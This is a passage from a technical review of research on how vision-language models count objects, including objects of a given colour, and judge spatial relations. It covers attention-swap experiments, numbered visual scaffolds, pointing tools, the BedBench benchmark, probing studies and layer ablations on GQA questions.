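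A match alone does not show that attention determines the coordinates, so the researchers tested this by swapping attention maps. They picked two objects, A and B, from a list the model had written. When the model was about to write A's coordinates, they replaced its attention map with the one from when it wrote B, and measured how much more likely it became to write B's coordinates. This effect also peaked sharply in layer 19. Each layer has several attention heads, which each compute their own attention map. A small group of heads in layer 19, which the team calls search heads, accounted for the effect.

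The swaps also revealed how the model keeps its place. Suppose it would normally list ten objects in order from 1 to 10:

- If it received the map for object 6 when it was due to write object 3, it wrote object 6 and went on to 7, leaving out 3, 4 and 5.
- If it received the map for object 3 when it was due to write object 6, it wrote object 3 a second time and then went on to 6 and 7. It did not repeat 4 and 5.
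- If the researchers exchanged the two maps, it jumped ahead to 6 and continued from there. When it later returned to 3, it resumed from the farthest object it had already listed.

Molmo therefore goes through the image in a fixed order and keeps some record of its progress. This helps it avoid starting over, but it probably won't return to an object it skips.

The team found similar heads in Qwen2.5-VL, although it identified them from only 37 swaps in 13 images. Stopping a few of these heads from attending to the image reduced accuracy substantially, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads had little effect. Training also made Qwen2.5-VL attend more to the target and much less to the distractors during visual search. This is the most direct evidence that pointing reduces interference, but it comes from artificial displays.

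### Adding lines and numbers to the image

A model can also be made to work through an image in order without training. In *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) drew three horizontal lines across each image, numbered the four strips and told the model to scan them in sequence. On flat artificial scenes with 10 to 20 objects, GPT-4o's counting accuracy rose from 12.0% to 38.8%. In visual search, its score rose from 0.48 to 0.73 out of 1. This score combines accuracy on images with and without the target, so a model that always answers "no" gets zero. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step, without the lines, helped less.

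GPT-4o gained less on photographs, where its counting accuracy rose from 29.8% to 35.7%. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on photographs fell slightly, from 18.9% to 17.3%, although it had risen from 5.8% to 40.8% on the flat scenes. That improvement was very uneven, with correct answers for 77% of the scenes with 20 objects and 10% of those with 18, which suggests that the model tended to answer with certain totals.

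The numbers on the strips mattered more for counting than the lines did. In a smaller comparison with GPT-4o, counting accuracy was 16.9% on plain images, 19.1% with unnumbered lines and 31.6% with numbered strips. For visual search, unnumbered lines gave almost the full benefit (0.70, against 0.73 with numbers). Search requires the model to bind colour to shape. Counting also requires it to remember what it has already counted, and the strip numbers probably helped with that.

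Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, point out that Izadi and colleagues changed the image and the prompt together. The earlier study found that scanning instructions worked less well without lines, but it did not test lines without instructions. Chen and Xu's team changed only the image. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mini, and let all of them write out their reasoning.

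Printing a number on every shape improved accuracy in counting one kind of shape by 6 to 17.5 percentage points. GPT-5.4 mini gained about 17 points. On plain images, 84.5% of its responses referred to shapes vaguely, with phrases such as "the upper-left one", or followed no clear scheme. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which already numbered the shapes itself in about half of its responses, gained only 6 points. Grid lines often made no difference or reduced accuracy.

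The team interprets this as a problem of keeping track of objects, separate from seeing them. That is plausible, but the printed numbers also make the shapes easier to see, because they mark where every shape is and show how many there are in total. The model only has to classify each shape and keep a tally.

### Newer models and real photographs

A model that places its own marks has to find the objects itself. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, gave nine models a tool that drew a numbered dot at any coordinates the model specified and then showed it the marked image. The models received no extra training for the task. For five of them, the table shows the percentage of exact counts without the tool and with it. Pointing error is the typical distance between a correctly placed dot and its object, in thousandths of the image's shorter side.

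| Model | Pointing error | Artificial dots (up to 60) | Photographs, 2–10 objects | Photographs, 8–80 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.6 | 100 → 94 | 89 → 87 | 52 → 45 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 8.7 | 48 → 36 | 66 → 79 | 25 → 32 |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.4 | 54 → 28 | 59 → 68 | 14 → 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.9 | 72 → 62 | 74 → 82 | 24 → 21 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.4 | 48 → 18 | 67 → 66 | 12 → 12 |

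On the photographs with few objects, only Qwen3-VL-32B's improvement was large enough to rule out chance. On the crowded photographs, the tool made no reliable difference to any of the nine models. Alghisi and colleagues had also found no benefit with small models. Asking Qwen2.5-VL 7B for points without training reduced its accuracy in the larger artificial scenes from 23% to 14%.

Jia and colleagues argue that pointing helps only a model that can point precisely. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.5, whose marks often missed the objects, lost the most on the artificial images. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which points precisely, did not gain either, but it was already at 100% on the dots. Gemini's marks did seem to determine its answer. When the researchers secretly deleted one correct mark, Gemini marked that object again in 84% of cases, compared with 33% for GPT-5 mini.

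In crowded photographs, models that pointed well failed mainly by leaving objects out. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 29% of objects and marked fewer than 2% twice. A model that follows a fixed route and never goes back, as Molmo does, would make the same kind of mistake. The models also rarely checked their work. In fewer than half of its attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro added more dots after seeing the marked image.

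Some of the scores without the tool are not single-pass answers. The prompt asked for only a number, but Gemini 3.7 Flash typically wrote 480 tokens of hidden reasoning first, and over 3,000 for 150 dots. Its accuracy shows that a strong model can count accurately without visible pointing, just as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found nearly every target among 32 letters in Wick's search experiments. Because Gemini reasoned before answering, its accuracy doesn't show that newer models can count large groups at a glance. The nine models do not include GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of late 2026.

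Real photographs remain difficult even for models trained to point. The Princeton and Mila team trained Qwen2.5-VL on 21,699 photographs with one to ten objects each. The copy trained to point did better than the copy trained to answer directly when there were more objects, but both had trouble even with the numbers of objects they had trained on. Alghisi and colleagues used photographs of household objects on tables and floors, some stacked or partly hidden. With 11 to 20 objects, models trained to answer directly were correct 2% to 19% of the time. Counting the points from models trained to point gave the correct answer 16% to 34% of the time, far below the 80% to 98% for artificial scenes.

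Training also requires examples of correct pointing. A program can generate these for artificial scenes because it sets each object's position, but the Princeton and Mila team doubts that this would work for a wide range of tasks. In *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) automated part of the work for photographs. They collected correct reasoning from a larger VLM and used Meta's image segmentation model SAM3 to locate the objects mentioned in that reasoning. This produced 19,909 examples with a point or box attached to each important object.

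The team first trained the four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to imitate the examples. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tried its own answers and was rewarded for correct final answers and for points or boxes that fell on the right objects. On two counting tests and four tests of spatial relations, the resulting models did better than both the original model and a version trained to reason without locations. Points worked better than boxes for counting. On the spatial tests, the small models matched and sometimes beat the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

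## Counting objects by colour

To count the red mugs on a table, a model has to find the mugs, pick out the red ones and count only those. Models have trouble picking out the right objects even in very simple pictures. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) found that VLMs counted geometric shapes reliably when an image contained only one type, but often failed when it contained two or more.

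### Flat shapes on a black background

*[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting* (Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues, 2025), which preceded the same group's work on pointing, tested models on images with no hidden objects and very little to recognize. Each image was a 9-by-9 grid with at most one object per cell. The targets were squares, circles, triangles or stars in one of six colours, making 24 kinds of target, and each image contained one to nine of them. The question named the target and listed the possible answers in shuffled order. The models had to reply in as few words as possible, so these are single-pass answers. Guessing would be right 11% of the time.

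Five of the seven models were small VLMs with 7 to 10 billion parameters. The other two, CLIP and CoCa, compared the image with each possible answer and picked the closest match. All seven could name the shapes and colours of these objects at least 91% of the time. The table shows the percentage of counts they got right. The last column gives the results after the researchers retrained only the output layer of each VLM.

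| Model | All 24 targets, no distractors | Magenta circles alone | Magenta circles among red circles | All 24 targets, output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 21 | 18 | 14 | – |
| CoCa | 48 | 59 | 10 | – |
| LLaVA-Interleave 7B | 46 | 54 | 30 | 67 |
| InternVL3 8B | 52 | 61 | 59 | 74 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 65 | 73 | 46 | 80 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 67 | 74 | 38 | 81 |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 75 | 77 | 57 | 89 |

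Adding red circles to a picture of magenta circles lowered every model's accuracy, from 59% to 36% on average. Distractors that looked less like the target lowered accuracy less. Average accuracy was 40% with magenta stars of the same size and 45% with small red stars, which differ from the target in size, colour and shape. Average accuracy also fell as the number of distractors rose, from 45% with one to 38% with nine. Interference between similar objects would produce this pattern. A model that ignored the description and counted everything would also lose accuracy, but it would lose as much with stars as with circles.

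InternVL3 was an exception, as its accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points when the distractors were stars. The researchers suggest this may be because its training included crowded scenes.

Five of the seven models counted clustered objects better than scattered ones, although the researchers had expected clustering to make counting harder because several objects might fall within one image patch. PaliGemma 2, the best counter overall, did much worse with clustered objects (60%, against 78% for scattered objects). When given a list of possible answers, the VLMs did better on nine objects than on six, seven or eight, perhaps because some models picked the largest option when they saw many objects. Without the list, their performance fell steadily as the number of objects rose.

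### From the last layer to a written number

A language model ends with an output layer, a table of weights with one row for each token the model can write. Suppose *h* is the vector that the last layer produces just before the answer, and *w_k* is the row for the digit *k*. Leaving aside a rescaling of *h*, the score for that digit is

$$s_k = w_k \cdot h$$

and the model writes the token with the highest score. The vector *h* could therefore contain the right count while the model still writes the wrong digit, if the rows respond to the wrong features of *h*.

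Alghisi and colleagues looked for this by training linear probes to read the count from the vectors at each layer of the five VLMs. At the last layer, the probes were almost perfect. LLaVA-OneVision's own answers, which come from the same vector, were about 30 percentage points less accurate, and the other models showed similar gaps. *RepProbe* (2026) found such a gap in a video model counting repeated actions, whose answers clustered on a few numbers whatever the true count. The paper explains that comparing probes with answers is fair because the output layer is also a linear map, so it could do anything with the vector that a linear probe can.

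The near-perfect probe results may overstate how well these models represent number. Each arrangement of objects appeared in 24 versions, one for each kind of target, and the researchers do not mention keeping these versions together when they divided the images into training and test sets. If the versions were split between the sets, a probe could have recognized some of the test arrangements from training.

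Retraining the output layer was a better test because the training and test objects were different. The researchers retrained only this layer of each model on white shapes and coloured plus signs, then tested it on the original 24 targets. Accuracy rose by 14 to 21 percentage points, from 61% to 78% on average. When they trained and tested on photographs instead, accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 points, to 62%.

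The retraining recovered 17 of the 39 points that separated the models from a perfect score. This shows that the output layer was one source of error among others, but does not establish the team's conclusion that it was the main one. The training and test images both covered counts from one to nine, so the result does not show whether the gain would extend to larger numbers.

Later studies support the idea of a mismatch between the stored count and the written one. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) trained one set of probes to predict the true count and another to predict the model's answer, and found that they relied on different directions in the model's vectors. Strengthening the true-count direction in one model improved its counting, which is evidence that the direction affects the answer. Using probes to detect likely errors and then asking the model again improved counting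 by up to 15.6%. The study covered only synthetic images with up to nine objects and models of up to eight billion parameters. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) found that in transformers, the networks behind language models, the count can lie at right angles to the output rows for the digits, in which case it has no effect on the digits' scores. Retraining just nine rows fixed much of the problem.

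*NumerosityVLM* (2026), which includes displays of up to 100 objects, reports that the vision encoders of both its stronger and its weaker models represented number well. The weaker models lost much of this information in the later layers of the language model, before the output layer, so a new output layer cannot recover it.

Researchers cannot run these tests on closed models, but newer closed models miscount too. In *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash was off by an average of 4.4 objects per image, Claude Opus 4.7 by 6.7 and GPT-5.4 by 8.6. A few very large errors account for much of these averages.

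### Coloured blocks seen from two sides

BedBench, the October 2026 benchmark from *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, tests whether a model can count the cubes of each colour in an object. Each object consists of 10 to 15 joined cubes in 4 to 12 colours. The model receives two pictures of the object, taken from above on opposite sides. A cube that appears in both pictures counts once, so the model has to match cubes between them. Many neighbouring cubes have colours of similar brightness, such as green and gold.

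BedBench was meant to exclude objects with hidden blocks, but a later check found that one of the 100 objects had a block that was almost invisible from both sides. Excluding that object changed no model's score by more than about a percentage point.

Besides the twelve open-weight models, the team tested GPT-5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all four with thinking on. Thirty volunteers each answered one question of every type. For six of the thirteen question types, the table gives the percentage of correct answers from people and from the best model on each.

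| Question | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object fit in a box of a given size? | 73.3 | 91.6 |
| Is any column more than three blocks high? | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| How many different colours are there? | 83.3 | 70.0 |
| How many blocks are there? | 76.7 | 40.0 |
| Which colour or colours are most common? | 76.7 | 37.0 |
| How many blocks are there of each colour? | 93.3 | 7.2 |

Gemma 4 31B scored 7.2% with thinking on, while the frontier models scored between 1% and 6%. GPT-6 Astra and the other leading models of late 2026 were not tested. They may do considerably better, as GPT-6 Astra did compared with GPT-5 on BEHAVIOR-Spatial.

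Thirty answers per question give only a rough estimate of human ability. The 95% confidence interval for the 93.3% figure runs from 79% to 98%. People did worse at naming the most common colour than at reporting all the counts, although the counts determine the most common colour. They answered the two questions about randomly chosen objects, so chance may explain this difference, but it cannot explain a gap of 86 points between people and models.

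### Scores without pictures

The high scores in the table do not all require good eyesight. The team asked three open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma 4 31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, the same questions without the pictures. All three then scored zero on the number of blocks of each colour. On several other questions, they kept much of their score by giving the same answer every time:

- Asked how many levels an object had, all three always answered three, which was right 43% of the time. With the pictures, they scored 61% to 72%.
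- Asked whether any column was more than three blocks high, Qwen3.5-27B always answered no and scored 77%. This is better than the human score and only 13 points below what the model achieved with the pictures.
- Asked for the total number of blocks, GLM-4.6V-Flash always answered ten. It scored 34% this way, compared with 22% when it could see the object.

The answer format can add to the problem. On a multiple-choice version of the block-counting question, Gemma 4 31B scored 100% without the pictures by always choosing the third option, which was always correct. Adding the pictures led it to choose other options some of the time, which lowered its score to 78%.

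Guessing works much less well when a model must report every colour's count. Giving the same answer every time would be right for at most one object in a hundred, so the low scores on this question measure the models' vision and counting more directly than the high scores on some of the other questions.

### Why complete answers are so rarely right

If a model gets each count right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance that *k* counts are all right is

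$$P(\text{all } k \text{ right}) = p^k$$

If a model counts each colour correctly 33% of the time, it gets all four counts right about 1.2% of the time. At 90% per colour, it gets all four right about 66% of the time. BedBench objects have nearly eight colours on average, and for eight colours the corresponding results are about 0.01% and 43%. A moderate improvement in the individual counts can therefore produce a very large change in the exact-match score.

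The open-weight models came close to this 33%. Without thinking, they correctly counted 32.5% of the colours present in an object, so most of their counts were wrong even without the strict scoring rule. They reported too many blocks for 53% of the colours and too few for 15%. They may have overcounted because they counted blocks twice when both pictures showed them, though the team did not test this directly. Accepting every count that was off by one block would have raised the exact-match score only to 21%.

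Independence is an approximation, because a model that gets one count right is more likely to get the others right. The team measured this by taking random groups of colours from each object. If an object has *m* colours and the model counts *c* of them correctly, the chance that a random group of *k* colours contains no error is

$$EM(k) = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

If a model counts six of eight colours correctly, a random group of four colours has a 15 in 70 (21%) chance of containing no errors. Averaged over objects and models, all four counts in a group were correct 3.7% of the time, about three times as often as they would be if errors were independent.

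Differences in difficulty are enough to cause this. A model that gets 60% of the counts right on half the objects and 6% on the other half still averages 33%, but it gets all four counts right about 6.5% of the time, nearly always on the easy objects. Confusing two colours has a similar effect. A model that mistakes a gold block for a yellow one can get both counts wrong, so errors cluster in some answers.

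The same arithmetic applies to a single count, because a model has to judge every object correctly to get the total right. Chen and colleagues, who showed that numbering shapes helps models keep track of them, also gave Claude Opus 4.7 two simpler tasks. The model counted all the shapes correctly in 96.5% of the scenes and judged whether a single cropped shape belonged to a given class with 95.9% accuracy. Yet it counted the shapes of that class correctly in only 72.0% of the scenes. At 95.9% per shape, a model would classify eight shapes without an error only about 72% of the time, so small recognition errors could account for much of the gap in scenes of that size. The results therefore don't quite support the team's conclusion that most of the errors do not come from missing or misreading individual shapes.

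*Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) reports the same gap between nearly right and fully right answers for Gemma 4 31B, tested on diagrams with thinking turned off. The model's average F1 score, which gives partial credit, fell only from 1.000 on the smallest grids to 0.978 on 6-by-6 grids, while the share of fully right answers fell far more.

### Simpler questions, flat tiles and more reasoning

A model might see the blocks correctly but mix up the counts when one answer contains as many as twelve. BedBench tested this by asking the open-weight models about one colour at a time. The average share of correct counts for colours in the object hardly changed, rising from 32.5% to 33.2%. Results for individual models varied widely, from a gain of 26 points for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to a loss of 33 points for one of the small Gemma models.

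When the models reported all the colours together, they correctly gave no blocks to 78% of the absent colours, but this fell to 50% when the team asked about each colour separately, perhaps because a question about purple blocks suggests that there are some. None of the combined answers was right for every colour.

The wording of the prompt mattered more. The original prompt contained a sample answer with 28 blocks, about twice as many as a real object has. Replacing it with a sample of 11 blocks raised Qwen3.5-27B's share of correct counts from 48% to 59%, and the model overcounted less often. Its share of fully correct answers rose only from 3% to 5%.

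Changing the picture had a much larger effect. The team redrew each object's blocks as flat tiles scattered across a single image without touching or overlapping. Qwen3.5-27B's exact-match score rose from 3.0% to 52.4%, and it counted 91% of the colours correctly. Most of its remaining mistakes came from calling a gold tile yellow. If gold and yellow counted as one colour, the score would be 89.8% for the tiles and 6.0% for the original objects.

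Qwen3.5-27B reported an average of 14.9 blocks for the solid objects, which had only 11.4, and 11.5 for the tiles. It can therefore count by colour when every block is separately visible. The tiles removed the overlap between blocks, the need to combine two views and the three-dimensional layout together, so the comparison does not show which of these matters most.

Thinking raised the open-weight models' average accuracy on the number of different colours from 27% to 41%, probably because a model can write down each colour as it finds it. Accuracy on the total number of blocks fell from 29% to 20%, and the exact-match score for the counts of each colour barely changed, from 0.7% to 1.0%.

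These models could use only about 1,000 tokens for thinking. For three other questions, the team tried limits of up to 4,096 tokens with the two largest dense models. Counting the different colours kept improving up to about 2,000 tokens, but the totals remained much less accurate than without thinking. The frontier models scored no more than 6% on the counts of each colour, even with high reasoning settings. The team read 44 reasoning traces that ended in wrong answers and found a mistake about what was in the picture in 42 of them. The models often built on the mistake instead of correcting it. A written trace does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, so these findings do not prove what caused the errors.

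Larger models did not solve the problem either. Accuracy on six types of question was 18 to 42 points higher with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model than with the smallest one, but the exact-match score for colour counts rose only from zero to 3%.

### Whether the counts reach the language model

To test whether the vision encoder loses information needed for a correct answer, the team trained probes on the frozen visual tokens of Qwen3.5-27B, at the point where they enter the language model. The team used 800 new objects for training and the benchmark's 100 objects for testing. A probe that could give more weight to certain tokens reported all the colour counts correctly for 65.0% of the objects, compared with 3.0% for the model itself.

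Scores depended heavily on the type of probe and the amount of training data. A probe that used only the average of the tokens in each picture reached 21%. Earlier probes of this kind, trained on about 80 objects, never exceeded 3.5%, which could have led the team to conclude that the encoder had lost the counts. The better probe's score was still rising when the training objects ran out, so its 65% is not an upper limit on the information in the tokens.

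The comparison between 65.0% and 3.0% favours the probe, because the model had no training on this task. The team also trained the language model in Qwen3.5-27B on the same 800 objects, leaving the encoder and the connecting network unchanged. The exact-match score rose from 3.0% to 68.6%. Both results show that the visual tokens contain enough information to get the counts right for most of the objects. They do not show that the model already had the counts in a usable form before this training, because both the probe and the trained model may have had to learn how to match the two views and how to tell gold from yellow.

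The results also don't show where the untrained model goes wrong. Alghisi and colleagues found a usable count just before the language model's output layer, but the BedBench probe shows only that the information was present at the beginning of the language model. The language model may fail to combine the views, lose track of the colours or write the wrong numbers, and the training could have reduced any of these errors.

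The encoder can also cause errors. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs to transcribe a grid of coloured cells as a grid of numbers. The encoders in two families of models preserved much more of the grid than the models wrote down, which agrees with the BedBench result. However, the errors also depended strongly on how the cells lined up with the borders of the image patches. Even a perfect language model would have to rely on the encoder's representation of a cell that lay across two patches.

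### Answers that contradict each other

BedBench tested whether the trained Qwen3.5-27B could tell which colour was most common after counting each colour. It asked the model for the most common colour or colours in three ways, using the pictures, a written list of the counts the model had reported earlier, and a written list of the correct counts. The table shows the percentage of right answers for all objects and for those whose colours the model had counted correctly.

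| What the model received | All objects | Objects it had counted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The pictures | 35.0 | 40.8 |
| Its own counts as text | 74.2 | 99.4 |
| The correct counts as text | 99.0 | – |

The model almost always found the largest number in a written list, so its 74.2% reflects errors in the counts. When it answered from the pictures, it was usually wrong even about objects it could count perfectly. Training had taught it to report counts when asked, but it did not reliably use this ability to answer a related question.

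The models already contradicted themselves before the training. Across the twelve open-weight models, the colours they named as most common matched their own counts for only 21.6% of the objects, compared with 2.4% expected by chance. The four frontier models, which reasoned before answering, reached 39.0%.

Totals agreed even less. Without thinking, the open-weight models' direct answers for the total number of blocks equalled the sum of their colour counts for 4.0% of the objects, no more often than chance. The direct answers were also more accurate, with 31.8% correct compared with 3.8% of the sums. The models evidently did not add up their colour counts to find the total. They may have estimated it from the size of the object, which would not require identifying the colour of any block.

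An easy remedy is to have the model write down its counts first, then answer the second question from that list. Models that point to objects before counting them benefit similarly from written steps. However, the answers can only be as accurate as the list, and without special training the models in this test almost never produced a correct list.

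## Judging spatial relations, alone and in chains of conditions

The models in BedBench often contradicted their own colour counts when asked for the same information in a different way. Some VLMs contradict their own left-right judgements in the same way, even when a picture contains only two objects.

### Left and right on an empty table

Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, tested models' spatial judgment with TableTest, a set of computer-generated pictures of two objects side by side on an otherwise empty table. The 4,032 pictures show every pair of 64 objects, such as a blender, a cupcake and a toaster, in both orders.

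They tested three small open-weight models, InstructBLIP, Llama 3.2 11B and Idefics2. Each correctly named objects shown one at a time at least 96% of the time, so most errors on the pairs should concern the relation. The team asked about the same pictures in eight ways, without telling the models to reason first, and expected an adequate model to score at least 90% on all eight. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of them.

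| Question | InstructBLIP | Llama 3.2 | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false: the blender is to the right of the cupcake? | 50 | 86 | 95 |
| Which of these four relationships does not hold? | 38 | 44 | 43 |
| Is the blender to the left of or to the right of the cupcake? | 51 | 98 | 85 |
| The same, with "inside of" as a third option | 31 | 97 | 90 |
| The ___ is to the left of the ___. | 36 | 26 | 39 |
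| The ___ is on the left side of the table. | 47 | 88 | 89 |
| The blender is to the ___ of the cupcake. | 52 | 74 | 84 |

Llama 3.2 was almost perfect when the question offered both directions, but it completed the sentence with two blanks correctly only about a quarter of the time. Strict scoring explains part of this, because a reply that named one object or described the whole picture counted as wrong. But the models could handle the format, since Llama 3.2 filled both blanks correctly 96% of the time and Idefics2 88% when a written description of where each object stood replaced the picture. With these descriptions, both also scored about 85% at choosing the relationship that does not hold, so the word "not" was only a small part of their difficulty with the pictures.

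The order of the options also affected accuracy. When the options were "left" and "right", the three models averaged 88–89% if the correct answer came first and 66–70% if it came second. Llama 3.2 did well in either order, so the difference came from the other two. Khemlani and colleagues suspected that the models favoured the first option, and added "inside of" as an option to test this. Its position changed the average by only about three points, so they dropped the explanation. The test may have been too easy to rule it out, since a model could favour the first plausible option and still reject an implausible one, such as a blender being inside a cupcake.

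InstructBLIP hardly used the pictures on the true-or-false question. It accepted 73% of the true statements and 77% of the false ones.

### Reversing the question or the objects

In the closest later test, *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) asked ten VLMs where one object was relative to another. They then either swapped the two objects in the picture or asked about the same picture with the objects named in the opposite order. Either change reverses the right answer, and a model earned credit only if it answered both the original and the changed version correctly.

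Five of the ten models were perfect on simple artificial scenes, so not all VLMs have the basic problem found in TableTest. Errors remained on photographs. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral answered 88.9% of the original questions correctly, but it answered both questions correctly in only 81.0% of the pairs with a reversed question and 78.3% of the pairs with exchanged objects. If its errors on the two versions were unrelated, it would get about 79% of pairs right (0.889 × 0.889). A model that answered both questions from the same interpretation of the scene would get both right or both wrong, so its score would stay near 89%.

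The team also traced how location information moves through three of the models by copying internal vectors from a run on one picture into a run on a version with the objects swapped. The visual tokens carry the information in the early layers, and the words in the question that name the two objects carry it in the middle layers. By the last layers, it has reached the position where the model writes its answer. Copying all the visual tokens changed 51% to 69% of answers, averaged over the layers. Copying only the tokens of the two objects and the rows or columns they occupied changed 5% to 34%. Much of the evidence about an object's location therefore lies outside the object's own tokens.

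To judge a spatial relation, a model needs the locations of both objects and must keep track of which one the question is about and which is the reference point. Song and colleagues found a direction in the models' vectors that represents this distinction. Shifting the vectors along that direction improved accuracy and consistency on photographs in most cases, without training.

*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) traces the models' sense of left and right to the vision encoder, which adds a code for each image patch's position. Mirroring only that code in three small models, without changing the picture, reproduced most of the answers they gave when the picture itself was mirrored. Some answers may have changed only because the code was disturbed. The study found no sign that the language model uses the row and column tags on its visual tokens to tell left from right,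 though this test was weak for Qwen2.5-VL.

### Questions as programs

Most instructions involve more than one relation or attribute. To answer "What size is the red mug to the right of the kettle?", a viewer has to find the kettle, look to its right for mugs, keep the red one and report its size. *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) contains 22 million questions about photographs, each generated from a program of such steps. Every photograph has a scene graph, which records its objects, their attributes and the relations between them, so a computer can find the right answer by running the program on the graph.

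The types of step resemble those in *CLEVR* (2016), where each has a defined input and output. A filter step takes a set of objects and an attribute and returns the objects that have it. A relate step takes one object and a relation and returns every object that stands in that relation to it. This is how the program for the mug question would run on the example table from the beginning of the report, with a large red mug left of the kettle and a small red and a small blue mug to its right:

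| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Select: kettle | The kettle |
| Relate: mugs to its right | Small red mug, small blue mug |
| Filter: red | Small red mug |
| Query: size | Small |

The program sets out what the question requires, but a VLM does not run it, and can get the right answer even if it skips a step. If the model ignored the colour here, it would be left with two small mugs and would still answer "small". If it ignored the relation, it would be left with two red mugs of different sizes and might pick the wrong one.

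Programs also show which answers follow from others. A model that answers "red" when asked the color of an apple should answer "no" when asked whether the apple is green. Hudson and Manning used such implications to test consistency six years before TableTest. People answered 89.3% of the GQA questions correctly, while strong models of 2019 scored 54.1% and a model that never saw the pictures scored 42.1%.

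### Disabling parts of a model

Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Fail?*, used these programs to study where Qwen2.5-VL-3B goes wrong. They took 500 GQA questions for each of seven types of step and located the visual tokens covering the object that mattered for that step. They then interfered with the model in one of its 36 layers at a time, in three ways:

- They replaced the object's vectors with the average of all the visual tokens, which removes the object but leaves the general look of the picture.
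- They stopped the answer position from attending to the object's tokens.
- They switched off the feedforward network, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, at the answer position or at the object's tokens.

Each time, they measured how much less likely the right answer *a* became, given the image *I* and the question *q*:

$$\Delta = \log p(a \mid I, q) - \log p(a \mid I, q;\ \text{with the interference})$$

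The table compares the largest drop over the layers between questions the model normally got right and those it got wrong. It uses Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. A positive value means the interference caused a larger drop on the questions the model normally got right.

| Step | Accuracy | Object removed | Attention blocked | Feedforward off at answer |
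|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select an object | 60.4% | +0.75 | −0.19 | −0.80 |
| Relate it to another | 44.8% | −0.17 | −0.32 | −0.17 |
| Verify a property or relation | 86.4% | +0.12 | +0.05 | −0.71 |
| Query an attribute | 67.4% | +0.15 | −0.02 | +0.33 |

For "select" questions, removing the object cut the probability of the right answer by about 62% when the model was normally right and by 39% when it was normally wrong. The team concludes that the model fails on these questions because it never makes proper use of the object. For "verify" and "query" questions, the model relied on the object about equally whether it was normally right or wrong, and the two cases differed in the feedforward network at the answer position. These attribute errors therefore seem to arise as the model forms its answer, after it has found the object.

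Relate questions were the hardest. For these, the clearest effect came from blocking attention to the object the relation leads to, mostly in layers 28 to 35. In "What is the piece of furniture to the right of the refrigerator?", that object is the furniture, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the model lost track of the refrigerator.

Gupta and colleagues argue that the model relies on the object's appearance instead of working out the relation, so access to the object does harm. Their results don't clearly support this. In the layer where blocking that access had the most effect, it made the right answer about 15% less likely on questions the model got right and 26% less likely on those it got wrong, so access apparently helped in both cases. The model may have been less certain on the questions it got wrong, which would make its answers easier to disrupt.

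The team then repeated the tests on 2,195 yes-or-no statements about a single relation, such as "The cat is behind the laptop". This time, switching off the feedforward network at the objects' tokens had the strongest effects, −0.60 for relations like "left of" and "behind" and −0.81 for relations like "on" and "inside". Blocking attention made no significant difference to either group. The team concludes that errors on single relations arise when the model encodes the objects, while errors on chains of relations arise when it retrieves an object late in processing.

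That is possible, but the two sets of questions also differ in format. The questions about single relations needed only a yes or no, while many relate questions needed a word that matched the expected answer. Some relate questions were also barely chains of conditions. For example, the model answered "water" to "Where is the girl?", which counted as wrong because the expected answer was "beach". The effects for select and relate also disappeared in tests of LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose encoder keeps objects less distinct. Only some of the attribute effects carried over, so these findings may apply only to one small model.

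The model answered 90.0% of questions with a filter step correctly, but this is weak evidence that it can filter. When the team replaced the pictures with plain grey or random noise, the model kept 66% of its original accuracy on these questions, compared with 32% on relate questions. One filter question asks whether "the bottle that is made of glass" is open or closed. The model can ignore the word "glass" unless the photograph also contains a plastic bottle.

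### Accuracy as conditions are added

If a model can make a mistake at each step, more steps should mean more errors. In *SPHERE*, Zhang, Ng and colleagues (2024) compared questions that need one skill, such as counting or judging positions, with questions that need two. They used 2,285 questions about photographs and told the models to answer directly, in a single pass. The best model scores were 78.2% on single-skill questions (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 58.6% on two-skill questions (GPT-4o). People scored 95.4% and 92.5%.

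Separate errors would account for some of this drop. GPT-4o scored 71.7% on position and 76.6% on counting. If these errors were independent, it would score about 55% on questions that require both, and it scored 54.4% when it had to count the objects in a given position. This comparison is rough because the position questions usually had two options, so guessing raised the score. GPT-4o's errors in judging size, however, depended on distance. It scored 89.4% when it compared the sizes of objects at similar distances, but 58.8% when one was farther away. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models judge size by how much of the picture an object fills, which works only when the objects are equally far away.

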